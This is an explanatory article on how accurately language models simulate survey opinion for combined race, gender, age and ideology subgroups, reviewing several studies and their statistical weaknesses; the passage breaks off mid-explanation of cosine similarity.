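# How accurately language models estimate public opinion across combined race, gender, age and other identities, and what the errors mean for policymakers

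## Simulated survey respondents and the problem of combined identities

Silicon sampling means using a language model's answers in place of those from human survey respondents. A researcher describes a person to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, adds a survey question and records the reply. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces a data file with the same rows and columns as a polling firm's. Academics use such files to pilot questionnaires, and start-ups sell them as market research. Kim, Wang and colleagues note in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) that US federal agencies increasingly use language models to analyse and simulate public opinion.

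Intersectional subgroups, people who share two or more stated identities, are the difficult case for the method. Examples include Black women aged 18 to 34 and young conservative Hispanic men. Ordinary polls reach few people in these groups, which makes simulated responses attractive but also hard to check.

### From a persona prompt to a table

Researchers call the instruction that describes the invented respondent a persona prompt. A short one might read:

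> You are a 29-year-old Black woman from Georgia. You have a college degree, call yourself a moderate and usually vote Republican. Should your state spend more on public transport? Reply with one option only: yes, no, not sure.

The model returns a word or two. The researcher stores it as one respondent's answer, changes the description and runs the prompt again.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes a full run of the procedure for the polling firm Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the outcome. Verasight had polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025. For each respondent, Morris and the firm's data team filled a template with the person's real age, gender, race, education, income, home state, ideology and party. They added a question, such as whether the persona approved of Donald Trump's work as president, and randomly flipped the order of the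 answer options. The model had to return one option word for word. After 1,500 calls, they had a synthetic answer to compare with each real one. They weighted both datasets identically, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample's make-up matched the population's, and then computed percentages. The percentage for all respondents is called the topline. Each subgroup in the table is called a cell and is listed with the number of real respondents in it.

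This kind of role-play is only one way to get an answer from a model. Each call produces a single choice, so any spread of opinion within a group can only appear across many calls. Where the model allowed it, Kim and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Personas with identical traits would then get the same answer, although real people with the same traits often disagree.

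Other researchers ask the model directly for the distribution of answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, instructed models to divide 1,000 hypothetical people who fit a profile among the answer options. Researchers can also skip the written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word before producing one, so they can read off the probabilities of the option letters A, B and C. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) names stated percentages and option probabilities as the two main ways to get a distribution from a model, and examines how far the most likely answers from the two methods disagree for the same group and question. A model's estimate of Black women's opinions, for example, can therefore depend on the method used to obtain it.

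The method's name comes from *Out of One, Many*, which Lisa Argyle and five colleagues published in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received, and gave it first-person backstories based on real participants in large US surveys, including the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They argued that a model contains many biases, each matching some part of the population, and that a suitable backstory selects the matching one. Critics at the time mostly treated a model's bias as one overall tilt. Argyle and colleagues called the degree of match algorithmic fidelity, meaning how closely the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the model mirror those in human subgroups. The early results looked good. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human-written word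 lists about the parties and 61.2% of GPT-3's. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier paper's comparison with election-survey respondents as a correlation above 0.90. Argyle and colleagues also claimed that the method applied to combined identities, such as Black immigrants and female Republicans.

One of their criteria, pattern correspondence, is the most relevant to combined groups. It requires that traits predict opinions in the model about as they do among people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models newer than GPT-3 fall far short of this. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, but 60 to 69% among simulated respondents. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. Simulated members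 of each party may therefore lean the right way on an issue but disagree with one another far too little, and any distinct views among Black Republicans or young conservative women would have to appear in that disagreement.

### Thirty Black Republicans

Rennard and Xypolopoulos open with a number that explains the appeal of the method. One wave of a major US panel, a standing group of randomly recruited people who answer surveys repeatedly, holds roughly thirty Black Republicans. For a simple random sample the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage is

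margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at 0.5 and n at 30, the square root comes to 0.091 and the margin to 0.179. A pollster who finds that half of the thirty support a policy has learned that true support probably lies somewhere between 32% and 68%, which is close to having learned nothing.

| Real respondents in the cell | Margin near 50%, simple random sample | Same margin with a design effect of 2 |
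|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 points | ±25.3 points |
| 105 | ±9.6 points | ±13.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |

The middle row is realistic because 105 of the 978 respondents in the climate survey that Kim and colleagues used were Black. If half of them are women, the margin of error for Black women alone is about 14 points. The right-hand column allows for weighting. Unequal weights reduce the information in a sample, and survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect. Rennard and Xypolopoulos put the average design effect at 1.8 to 2.0 in their panel data, so a weighted sample there carries about as much information as a simple random sample half its size.

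Collecting more data helps slowly, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. A pollster with thirty Black Republicans per wave would need about 33 waves to reach a thousand responses, and these would add less information than responses from a thousand different people, because a panel interviews many of the same people again. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) describes these sparse subgroups as a problem even for surveys that look large, because every added trait divides the sample again. Multilevel regression and poststratification is a partial remedy that estimates a small group's opinions partly from the larger groups around it.

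Silicon sampling can simulate a thousand Black Republicans for little more than the cost of simulating thirty, but the ±3 points in the bottom row do not apply to the simulated sample. The formula measures the random error that comes from sampling real people. A thousand calls to a model can estimate the model's own average for Black Republicans very precisely, but they do not reduce the gap between that average and the opinion of actual Black Republicans.

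Shor and colleagues tested 18 models against the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had over 17,000 respondents. They found that the models did substantially worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This contradicts the sales pitch for simulated respondents. But results for small groups should be read with some caution, because a percentage from a few dozen people is itself noisy, and even a perfect simulation would appear to miss it.

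### Two meanings of "intersectional"

Kimberlé Crenshaw, an American legal scholar, introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 when writing about harms to Black women that courts overlooked because they treated race and sex discrimination separately. For example, a firm might hire Black men for the factory floor and white women for the office. It could point to its Black employees and its female employees, even though it had shut out Black women. Crenshaw's concept concerns how institutions produce such exclusion and what it is like to live with it.

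The studies of simulated opinion test something much narrower. They ask whether a combined group's survey answers match what its separate identities would predict, and whether a model's answers for that group match the real ones. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 60% of all adults support a policy, along with 70% of Black adults and 64% of women. Being Black goes with a difference of +10 points from the population, and being a woman with +4. If the differences simply add up, support among Black women should be

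60 + 10 + 4 = 74%.

In this additive combination, the combined group differs from the population by the sum of its single-identity differences. Suppose a survey finds 68%. The interaction, the part that the sum does not explain, is 68 − 74 = −6 points. The separate tables for race and gender would not show it.

Adding percentages can give impossible results near the ends of the scale, such as a total above 100%. The common alternative is to add on the log-odds scale, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%. In this example, that method predicts 73.4% instead of 74%, so the choice makes little difference. Rennard and Xypolopoulos add percentages for much the same reason, since the differences they observe are mostly small.

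Sample size matters a good deal more. If the 68% came from 105 Black women, its margin would be about 9 points, and an interaction of −6 could easily be chance. Telling it apart from zero would take around 230 Black women, before any allowance for weighting or for error in the predicted 74%. Much of the argument about whether models get interactions right therefore concerns quantities that a typical survey can barely detect in humans. (With large pooled samples Rennard and Xypolopoulos find real American subgroups close to additive, while the models they tested tend to behave as if one of two stated identities were missing.)

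The narrow sense leaves out most of what Crenshaw was talking about. A group can face severe and specific disadvantage even when the interaction is zero. Exactly 74% of Black women might hold a view, for reasons that neither Black men nor white women share, and a multiple-choice item would not record those reasons or any concern that pollsters didn't think to ask about. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say explicitly that their test neither captures nor contradicts the structural account.

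The categories used to study combined identities can be too coarse. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) crossed race, gender and ideology to form twenty groups, but divided race only into White and Non-white, which the researchers acknowledge is coarse. A Black woman and an Asian woman with the same ideology fall into the same group, so the design cannot detect an error that affects only one of them.

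### Two ways to measure an error

Kim and colleagues use the signed gap, which is the model's answer minus the human answer on a common scale. On a climate question where higher numbers mean more concern, a positive gap means that the model overestimates a group's concern. The gap can also be calculated from percentages. In Morris's comparison, 85% of simulated Black respondents disapproved of Trump, against 70% of real ones, a signed gap of +15 points.

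A signed gap between average answers can hide large errors in how the answers are distributed. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a four-point scale and half answers 4, while the model predicts that half answer 2 and half answer 3. Both averages are 2.5, so the gap is zero even though none of the simulated answers match the real ones.

Total variation distance catches this. It is the share of a group that would have to change answers for two distributions to match, and the calculation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

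TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Rennard and Xypolopoulos illustrate the measure with a question on how much people worry about paying their bills, with the options "a lot", "a little" and "not at all". The population splits 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26, while people earning $100,000 or more split 0.12, 0.43 and 0.45. The absolute differences are 0.22, 0.03 and 0.19, which add up to 0.44, and half of that is 0.22. To match the population, 22 of every 100 high earners would have to switch to "a lot", 3 of them from "a little" and 19 from "not at all". The sum is halved because it counts each switcher twice, once at the old answer and once at the new.

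Here the formula compares the real distributions for high earners and the whole population, so it measures how much the group differs from the population. If a simulated distribution replaces either one, the formula measures the model's error.

The distance has no sign, so it does not show whether a model made a group too liberal or too conservative. It also cannot fall below zero, so random noise pushes it up instead of averaging out, which matters for small cells. Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculate the sampling noise floor, the score a perfect simulator would get, for a four-option question with evenly split answers. It is about 0.15 against a cell of 20 real people and about 0.07 against a cell of 100. An error of 0.15 could therefore be a serious failure in a large cell but only sampling noise in a very small one.

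### When errors cancel

People usually check the topline results first, and these can look fine even when the estimates for subgroups are wrong. In Morris's best run, 39% of the synthetic sample approved of Trump and 60% disapproved, compared with 42% and 55% of the real sample. But disapproval was 15 points too high among Black respondents and 20 points too low among those the survey classed as "other race". Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the total. Morris observes the same effect among individuals, where the model misclassified roughly a fifth of Trump's real opponents as supporters and about the same share of his real supporters as opponents.

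In a 2024 study using GPT-3.5, an older model, Sun and colleagues built personas by drawing each of eight traits separately from its distribution among 5,441 election-survey respondents. A persona's race therefore had no bearing on its party, although the two are correlated in real populations. In the data of Rennard and Xypolopoulos, the least typical pairs, such as Black Republicans, occur at about 0.14 times the rate that independent draws would give, so a sample drawn from that population by Sun's method would contain about seven times as many of them as it should. The simulated vote shares were still close to the real one, with ten runs giving Joe Biden between 56.6% and 58.0%, against 58.9% among the real respondents. Personas copied from real individuals gave 55.6%, which is further off. If drawing traits separately can improve the overall vote estimate, that estimate is a very weak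 test of whether a model handles combined identities correctly.

On ten policy and social issues, the same method fitted some groups much worse than others. Sun and colleagues scored the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, which is zero when they match perfectly. It averaged 0.25 for White respondents and 0.63 for Black respondents, the highest of the 23 groups they examined.

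Checking one identity at a time may not expose the problem either. Take an invented town with 250 adults in each of four groups, and a model that estimates their support for a new bus line:

| Group | Real support | Model's estimate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Younger men | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Older women | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Older men | 30% | 20% | −10 |

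Real support in the whole town is 50%, and the model estimates it correctly. The model also matches real support among younger people (60%), older people (40%), women (60%) and men (40%). An auditor who checked only these figures would find no error, although the model is off by 10 points for every combination of age and gender. To detect the error, the auditor would have to compare the four combined groups, with enough real respondents in each. With 250 per group, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a 10-point error stands out. With 30, the margin is about 18 points, and the same error could be mistaken for sampling noise.

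## Comparisons with real respondents, one profile at a time

To find out whether a model is wrong about Black women or young conservative Hispanic men, a researcher needs real answers from those people. The most direct design, which Morris used, builds each persona from a respondent to an existing survey. The researcher can then compare each simulated answer with the answer of the person whose traits went into the prompt. Averaging the differences over a group gives the size and direction of the model's error for that group.

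Pairing also gives the simulated sample the same mix of people as the real one. Both contain the same number of Black Republicans, for example, so an error cannot come from including too many of them, as it could when Sun and colleagues drew each trait separately. But even an ideal model would mispredict many individuals' answers if it knew only their demographics. Group averages are more informative, though the number of real people in the group limits their reliability. Six models answering 20 questions about one woman produce 120 comparisons that all rely on one person's answers.

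### Climate opinion in 2017 and 2021

Lee, Peng and colleagues (2023) applied this design to climate opinion in *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using respondents from the 2017 and 2021 waves of Climate Change in the American Mind, a nationally representative survey that Yale and George Mason University run. Some prompts described the persona only by demographics, for example as a Black woman aged 30 to 44. Others added survey answers on how important the person thought global warming was, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they knew of the scientific consensus.

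With demographics alone, the models reproduced presidential votes well and climate opinion badly. The research team's summary, George Mason University's *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (2024), gives a demographics-only estimate that nearly everyone in the country believes global warming is happening, compared with about 73% in the survey. The three added measures helped a great deal. In the *PLOS Climate* version, Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4's accuracy with these measures included was between 53% and 91%.

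Telling a model how important global warming is to someone already gives it much of the answer to whether that person worries about it, a problem Kim and colleagues call circularity. An agency with such detailed measures for each respondent could usually have asked the question it wanted to simulate.

Even the best combination, GPT-4 with the extra measures, underestimated the share of Black Americans who believe that global warming is happening, although its national estimate for belief was close. Lee and colleagues also found that the models tended to underestimate how much Black Americans worry about global warming. The analysis treated Black Americans as one group and did not examine whether the error differed between Black women and Black men.

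### Six models and 978 profiles

Kim and colleagues studied that question using the December 2024 wave of the same survey. They drew 1,000 of its 1,013 respondents at random and excluded 22 who answered "don't know" to any of the 20 questions, which left 978. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, as well as small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. These four small models have 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and make up two thirds of the pooled results.

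Each prompt stated the respondent's age, race, gender, education, household income, ideology, party and region, and whether they were religious. One prompt described a 40-year-old White man from the West with a bachelor's degree and an income of $100,000 or more, who was somewhat conservative, Republican and religious. The researchers repeated the description before every question and required a single number in reply. Unlike the real respondents, the models had no "don't know" option. A complete run would have produced 978 × 6 × 20 = 117,360 answers, and the analysis used 113,642 usable pairs.

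The questions had different numbers of options, so the researchers converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled answer = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

For example, "somewhat worried" is option 3 of 4, which becomes (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67. The study then took the signed gap between the two scaled answers, which is positive when the model's answer is more pro-climate than the person's.

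The published numbers fit a slightly different method from the stated one. Real answers to the worry question, which runs from 1 to 4, have a standard deviation of 1.03 points. Under the stated method, squaring this and dividing by 3² gives a variance of 0.118. The supplement lists 0.0425, which matches dividing by 5². The other questions follow the same pattern, so Kim and colleagues seem to have scaled every question as if it ran from 1 to 6. A step on a four-option question then counts as 0.20 instead of 0.33. This cannot change the sign of a gap on a single question, but it makes most gaps look smaller than they are and gives extra weight to the few questions with longer scales.

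In a related mistake, the standing instruction to the models offered the numbers 1 to 6 for every question, and GPT-5 and Gemma 3 sometimes gave numbers that were not among a question's options. The summary statistics still include these invalid answers.

To separate the traits from one another, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how the gap changes with each trait while holding the others constant:

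gap = β₁ female + β₂ age + β₃ race + β₄ ideology + β₅ education + β₆ income + β₇ region + β₈ religious + question effect + model effect + error

The question and model effects account for some questions and some models producing larger gaps for everyone. The researchers left party out because it overlaps with ideology. They also clustered the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in each estimate) by respondent, because one person's 120 comparisons are not independent of each other.

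Kim and colleagues describe the regression coefficient for women, −0.021, as underestimating women's climate concern, but it measures women only relative to men. It means that the gap, the models' estimates minus the human responses, was 0.021 lower for women than for otherwise similar men. The models' pooled averages were above the human averages on 16 of the 20 questions, and the mean gap over all 20 was about +0.03. The average gap was therefore roughly +0.02 for women and +0.04 for men, which means the models overestimated both groups' concern, but overestimated women's by less.

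### Less variety, but not between all groups

On average across the 20 questions, the variance of the models' answers was 0.72 times that of the human answers. The ratio was below 1 on 19 questions and was lowest, at 0.49, on the questions about scientific consensus and about when global warming will start to harm people in the United States.

Pooling the six models partly hides how little each model's answers vary, because disagreement between models looks like variety among people. One question asked how often respondents hear about global warming in the media. GPT-4o chose the highest option for every persona, while Gemma 3 mostly chose low ones. The ratio of model variance to human variance was 0.90 for the pooled answers, but averaging the six models' own variances gives 0.40. The same calculation over all 20 questions, using the published standard deviations, gives about 0.57. A researcher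 who relies on one model can therefore expect to lose over 40% of the human variance.

Simulated answers can vary too little from person to person without understating the differences between groups. Kim and colleagues also ran the regression separately on the human and model answers, which shows the group differences directly.

| Difference, other traits held constant | Real respondents | Models |
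|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.043 | +0.021 |
| Very liberal compared with moderate | +0.115 | +0.097 |
| Liberal compared with moderate | +0.091 | +0.061 |
| Conservative compared with moderate | −0.121 | −0.111 |
| Very conservative compared with moderate | −0.177 | −0.254 |
| Hispanic compared with White | +0.044 | +0.033 |
| Black compared with White | +0.025 | +0.055 |

Most of the differences shrank in the simulation (compression), but two grew. The gap between very liberal and very conservative people rose from 0.292 among real respondents to 0.351 in the models, and the gap between Black and White respondents doubled. Kim and colleagues summarise their results as compression, with the models overstating concern among less concerned groups. Very conservative respondents, the least concerned ideological group, are a clear exception, because the models understated their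 concern. After allowing for question and model, traits accounted for 38% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 23% in the human ones.

### The gender difference, by race

In the first row of the table, the models get the direction of the gender difference right but understate its size. If a man scored 0.400, an otherwise identical woman would average 0.443 in the survey and 0.421 in the simulation, so the models reproduced only about half of the difference. All six models understated it, although they disagreed about much else. For instance, Llama 3 made conservatives too pro-climate relative to moderates (+0.075), while GPT-5 made them not pro-climate enough (−0.027).

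Kim and colleagues repeated the regression within each racial group. The coefficient for women was −0.030 among White respondents and −0.037 among Hispanic respondents, the same understatement as before, but +0.042 among Black respondents. The models estimated that women were more concerned than men in all three groups. This was the right direction for White and Hispanic respondents, but in the survey Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men.

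The strongest evidence for this is a direct test of whether the gender coefficient differs between Black and White respondents. The difference is 0.073, with a standard error of 0.023, so chance alone would rarely produce it. However, the regression contains 33 such interactions between race and other traits. Multiplying the p-value by 33, a common and rather strict correction for running many tests, raises it to about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

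The claim that Black women are less concerned than Black men has weaker support. The coefficient of +0.042 is the models' gender difference minus the human one. If the models estimated Black women's concern as 0.021 higher than Black men's, the same difference as for women overall, the human difference must be about −0.021. Its standard error is probably about as large, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 105 real people. The true difference could therefore easily be zero or slightly positive. The survey has run twice a year since 2008, and combining several waves would give a much better estimate of the human difference.

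Kim and colleagues are also inconsistent about Black men. In the overall results, they report that the models overestimate Black respondents in most subgroups. In the discussion, they say the models underestimate Black men and overestimate Black women, and use this to explain why Lee and colleagues found an underestimate for Black Americans as a whole. Elsewhere, they limit the underestimate to Black conservative men.

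Their coefficients give a rough estimate for Black men. The gap for Black respondents is 0.030 higher than for White respondents. If half of each group are women, the two gender coefficients account for (0.042 + 0.030) / 2 = 0.036, slightly more than the whole difference. This leaves the gap for Black men about 0.006 below that for White men, a negligible difference. Because the models' averages were generally too high, the error for Black men as a whole was probably an overestimate too. The contradiction with Lee and colleagues therefore remains, and differences in models, prompts and survey waves could each be part of the reason.

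### Prompts with a single trait

Many audits of language models vary one trait and leave out all others. Kim and colleagues also tested prompts that gave only one trait of the persona, such as being female or Black. For each trait, they drew 100 respondents at random and repeated the draw five times. The sign of the error was the opposite of the full-profile result for four of the seven traits: gender, race, region and education. Given only gender, the models overestimated women relative to men by 0.135, whereas with the full profile they underestimated them by 0.021. Given only race, they underestimated Black respondents relative to White ones by 0.076, whereas with the full profile they overestimated them by 0.030.

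The two gender figures may be in different units. A second table in the supplement lists full-profile effects of −0.117 for gender and 0.148 for race, about five times as large as the regression coefficients. That ratio is expected if the second table uses raw answer points and the regression uses the 0-to-1 scale. The 0.135 also appears in the second table, so it may be only about 0.027 on the regression's scale, which would still be a reversal, but a modest one.

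Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal for gender to race, because the models underestimate White women and overestimate Black women, and a prompt that mentions only gender cannot capture this difference. Their own follow-up experiment contradicts this explanation. When they removed traits from the full profile step by step, the gender effect stayed between −0.117 and −0.143, even when the prompt contained only gender and income, with no mention of race. A simpler possibility is that a model given only gender bases its whole answer on a gender stereotype, and any further detail reduces the stereotype's influence.

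The race effect was less stable. With the full profile, the model's estimates for Black respondents appeared too high (+0.148), but the effect was close to zero after the researchers removed political ideology, and negative with race alone. An agency that tests a model using race alone could therefore decide to correct estimates for Black respondents upwards, then use the model with full profiles, where the estimates need correcting downwards.

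### A handful of very conservative Black respondents

Among very conservative Black respondents, the average gap was −0.19 for men, the largest underestimate of any group in the data, and +0.05 for women. The signs were reversed among very conservative Hispanic respondents, at +0.10 for men and −0.14 for women.

The published averages also show how few people these figures describe. The gap for all very conservative Black respondents was −0.155. It must be the average of the men's and women's gaps, weighted by their numbers, so the share of women, w, follows:

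−0.155 = −0.19 × (1 − w) + 0.05 × w

w = 0.035 / 0.24 ≈ 0.146

About one in seven of the very conservative Black respondents was a woman, though rounding in the published gaps allows anything from 12% to 17%. The supplement lists 105 Black respondents and 89 very conservative ones, but not how many were both. If race and ideology were unrelated, there would be about 105 × 89 / 978 ≈ 10 of them. The only whole numbers near that total that fit the percentages are one woman among six to eight people, or two among twelve to sixteen. The finding that models overestimate very conservative Black women is therefore probably based on one or two women.

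The regression results do not show this weakness. The coefficient for being both female and very conservative among Black respondents is +0.198, with a seemingly small standard error of 0.082, but clustered standard errors are unreliable when a coefficient depends on so few people. If all the evidence comes from one woman, the regression can fit her average exactly, leaving almost no error to measure. The standard error then does not reflect how much another very conservative Black woman might have differed from her.

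Kim and colleagues also estimated the interaction between gender and ideology at four levels of ideology in four racial groups. That makes 16 coefficients, and about one of them would pass a 5% threshold by chance. The p-value for the Black coefficient is about 0.016, but multiplying it by 16 to correct for the number of tests raises it to about 0.26, well above the threshold. The Hispanic coefficient of −0.227 narrowly passes the same correction, at about 0.045, but it also comes from very few people. By the same reckoning, only about 12 of the 135 Hispanic respondents would be very conservative.

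The researchers acknowledge part of this. They did not preregister their analysis (publish a fixed plan before collecting the data) or correct for multiple comparisons, and they call all their results exploratory and hypothesis-generating. They are less careful in their closing discussion, where they extend the result from "very conservative" to "conservative" women by stating that the models overestimate Black conservative women and underestimate Hispanic conservative women. Among people who chose plain "conservative", the corresponding interaction coefficients were −0.018 and −0.022, with standard errors of about 0.07, so neither differs detectably from zero.

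Some of the study's claims are much better supported than others. The reduced variance appears on nearly every question, and the understated gender difference appears in every model. The different gender error for Black Americans is plausible and should be tested with more respondents. The three-way result should not guide decisions about outreach to conservative Black or Hispanic voters until someone has repeated it with at least several dozen people in each cell.

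### Singapore and Chile

Researchers have used the same design outside the United States, though seldom for combined groups. One exception is a study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues (2026), which compared accuracy for groups such as Chinese men and Indian Muslims. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) report in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* that accuracy in that study was higher for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas and much lower for Malays aged 35 to 44. They found no other earlier work on simulating Singaporean public opinion specifically.

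That counts as a test of combined identities, and it suggests that the simulation fits best where ethnicity and religion match Singapore's majority or a faith common in the West. It does not show whether the combination itself causes the error, because accuracy for Malays aged 35 to 44 could be low only because it is low for Malays of every age. To find an interaction, a researcher would need to compare the group's score with the scores for all Malays and for everyone aged 35 to 44. Accuracy, like total variation distance, also does not show whether the model overestimates or underestimates support for a given answer.

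Lam and colleagues compared a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They gave the model each respondent's profile 30 times, describing the person by 14 traits, including ethnicity, religion, home language and job. The 27 questions covered immigration and whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified. On average, a simulated person gave the same answer as the real counterpart about 40% of the time.

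The errors were large on some questions and negligible on others. Real respondents rated the acceptability of benefits fraud at 2.51 on a ten-point scale, and practically every simulated one rated it at 1, "never justifiable". Real Singaporeans were divided over whether immigrants fill important job vacancies, averaging 1.24 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), while the simulated average was 2.00. Newer models have evidently not solved the problem of missing disagreement. Lam and colleagues report results for the whole sample only, so the study offers no evidence about single or combined groups. (Its main question was whether a model does worse when it answers the whole questionnaire at once, and it did not.)

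The Chilean study, *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025), appears larger because it reports 189,696 synthetic profiles. That number is the product of 1,482 real respondents, two kinds of prompt, four models and 16 questions, so it counts simulated answers rather than different people. The respondents came from a face-to-face survey by the Centro de Estudios Públicos, a Chilean research institute, in August and September 2024.

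For the comparison between groups, González-Bustamante and colleagues used one model, GPT-4o-mini, and split the respondents by area, gender and age, one trait at a time. They scored each group with the F1-score, which combines how often the model is right when it picks an answer with how many of the people who gave that answer it identifies. The model matched respondents aged 45 to 59 best, scoring an average of 3.4 percentage points higher for them than for those aged 18 to 29. Scores did not differ significantly between women and men or between urban and rural areas. The study did not test any combined group, so it cannot rule out an error like the one in the bus-line example.

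The highest scores in the Chilean study need a second look. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all reached an accuracy of 0.940, a precision of 0.883 and an F1-score of 0.911. Three different models are unlikely to agree to the third decimal by skill. These are exactly the scores for giving everyone the same answer when 94% of people gave it:

precision = 0.94² = 0.884

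F1 = 2 × 0.94² / (1 + 0.94) = 0.911

(The published 0.883 differs because the 94% is rounded.) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini show the same pattern on trust in Congress, where 89.3% of respondents gave the most common answer. González-Bustamante and colleagues call the performance on trust questions excellent, but giving the same answer for everyone provides no information about who holds which view. This pattern may also explain the age result. A model that mostly returns the most common answer will score best in the age group that gives that answer most often, however little it captures about that group.

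Extra information helped less in Chile than in the American climate study. González-Bustamante and colleagues first tested 13 models on a question about the country's economy, adding political interest and ideology to the demographic prompt. Accuracy rose for five models, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. George Mason University's climate prompts had added information related to global warming itself. General political leanings seem to be a poor substitute for attitudes on the survey topic.

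### Chinese and American models on each other's publics

In *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models simulate public opinion more accurately for the country where they were built. They compared two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, with two American ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They excluded a third Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, because on average 57% of its replies were unusable. The models simulated 2,457 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and 2,000 people from Zuobiao, a large online survey of political attitudes in China. The American profiles included race, religion, ideology and party, but the Chinese ones contained only gender, age, education and income.

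Models from the same country differed in which party they matched better on abortion. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched 65% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans, and Llama 3.3, an American model, matched 59% and 33%. Qwen2.5, also Chinese, matched 33% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, and GPT-4o, also American, matched 22% and 60%. Writing the prompts in Chinese improved the results for Chinese respondents on some topics but not on others.

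Qi and colleagues asked four models whether rich people deserve better medical services, with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, matched the answers of 55% of low-income Chinese respondents. The other three matched between 11% and 14%, which is worse than picking an option at random. But Qwen2.5 gave the same answer for 99.89% of the low-income personas, or all but one of the 878, so its 55% is the share of low-income respondents who held that view.

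Like the Chilean researchers, Qi and colleagues broke their results down by one trait at a time. They did not score low-income women separately from low-income men, or low-income graduates separately from low-income people without a degree. But Qwen2.5 gave nearly every low-income persona the same answer to this question, so it could not reproduce any difference of opinion between those combined groups.

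## Experiments that add identities one by one

When Kim and colleagues removed traits from a full profile, the models' error for Black respondents shrank and then changed sign. This showed that the mix of traits in a prompt matters, but 978 respondents were too few to check every combination against real answers. Other researchers start with a single trait and add more. They might ask a model about Black Americans, then about Republicans, then about Black Republicans, and compare each answer with a survey of the same group. If the model uses both traits, its answer should move at each step in the same direction as real opinion and by about as much.

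Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran this experiment on 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. Each wave had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents and 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions. The profiles drew on seven traits (age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education) with 31 values in total, such as "Black" or "Republican". These values give 31 profiles with one trait and 405 with two, and the researchers added 1,355 with three. They calculated a group's real distribution of answers when at least 20 of its members had answered. Eight models then estimated how 1,000 hypothetical people with each profile would divide among the answers to each question. Including side experiments, the models produced 21.1 million distributions.

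### One trait

Before combining traits, Rennard and Xypolopoulos used total variation distance to measure how far each trait alone moves a group's answers from those of the whole population. Among real respondents, religion made the biggest difference on most survey waves, race on crime and the economy, and party only on the political waves. In the answers from GPT-4o-mini, the study's reference model, party made the biggest difference on 12 of the 15 topics.

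| Trait | Average real distance from the population | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.039 | 0.074 |
| Party | 0.071 | 0.130 |
| Race | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Religion | 0.088 | 0.093 |

On average, the model overestimated how much opinions differed by gender and party, but was about right for race and religion. It still made large errors on some questions. On worry about paying bills, the simulated high earners differed from the population by 0.55, when the real difference was 0.22. On worry about jobs, Hispanic respondents actually differed by 0.23, but the model gave them the same distribution of answers as everyone else.

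Some of the exaggeration may be noise, which inflates this kind of distance. When the researchers ran one whole wave four times, GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same prompt differed between runs by 0.119 on average.

### Errors as tracers

The error in a simulated answer for Black Republicans can help reveal which traits produced the answer, which the answer alone does not show. For example, a model might overestimate support for one option whenever the prompt mentions Black respondents and for a different option whenever it mentions Republicans. If both traits shaped the answer for Black Republicans, both errors should appear in it.

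Take an invented question on whether police budgets should rise, stay the same or fall, and a model that is right about the population as a whole. Its errors, in percentage points, are:

| Profile | Rise | Same | Fall | Similarity to the error for Black Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Republican | 0 | −10 | +10 | 0.58 |
| Both errors added | +10 | −20 | +10 | 0.91 |
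| Black Republican | +9 | −10 | +1 | |

The last column is the cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of errors and ignores their size:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

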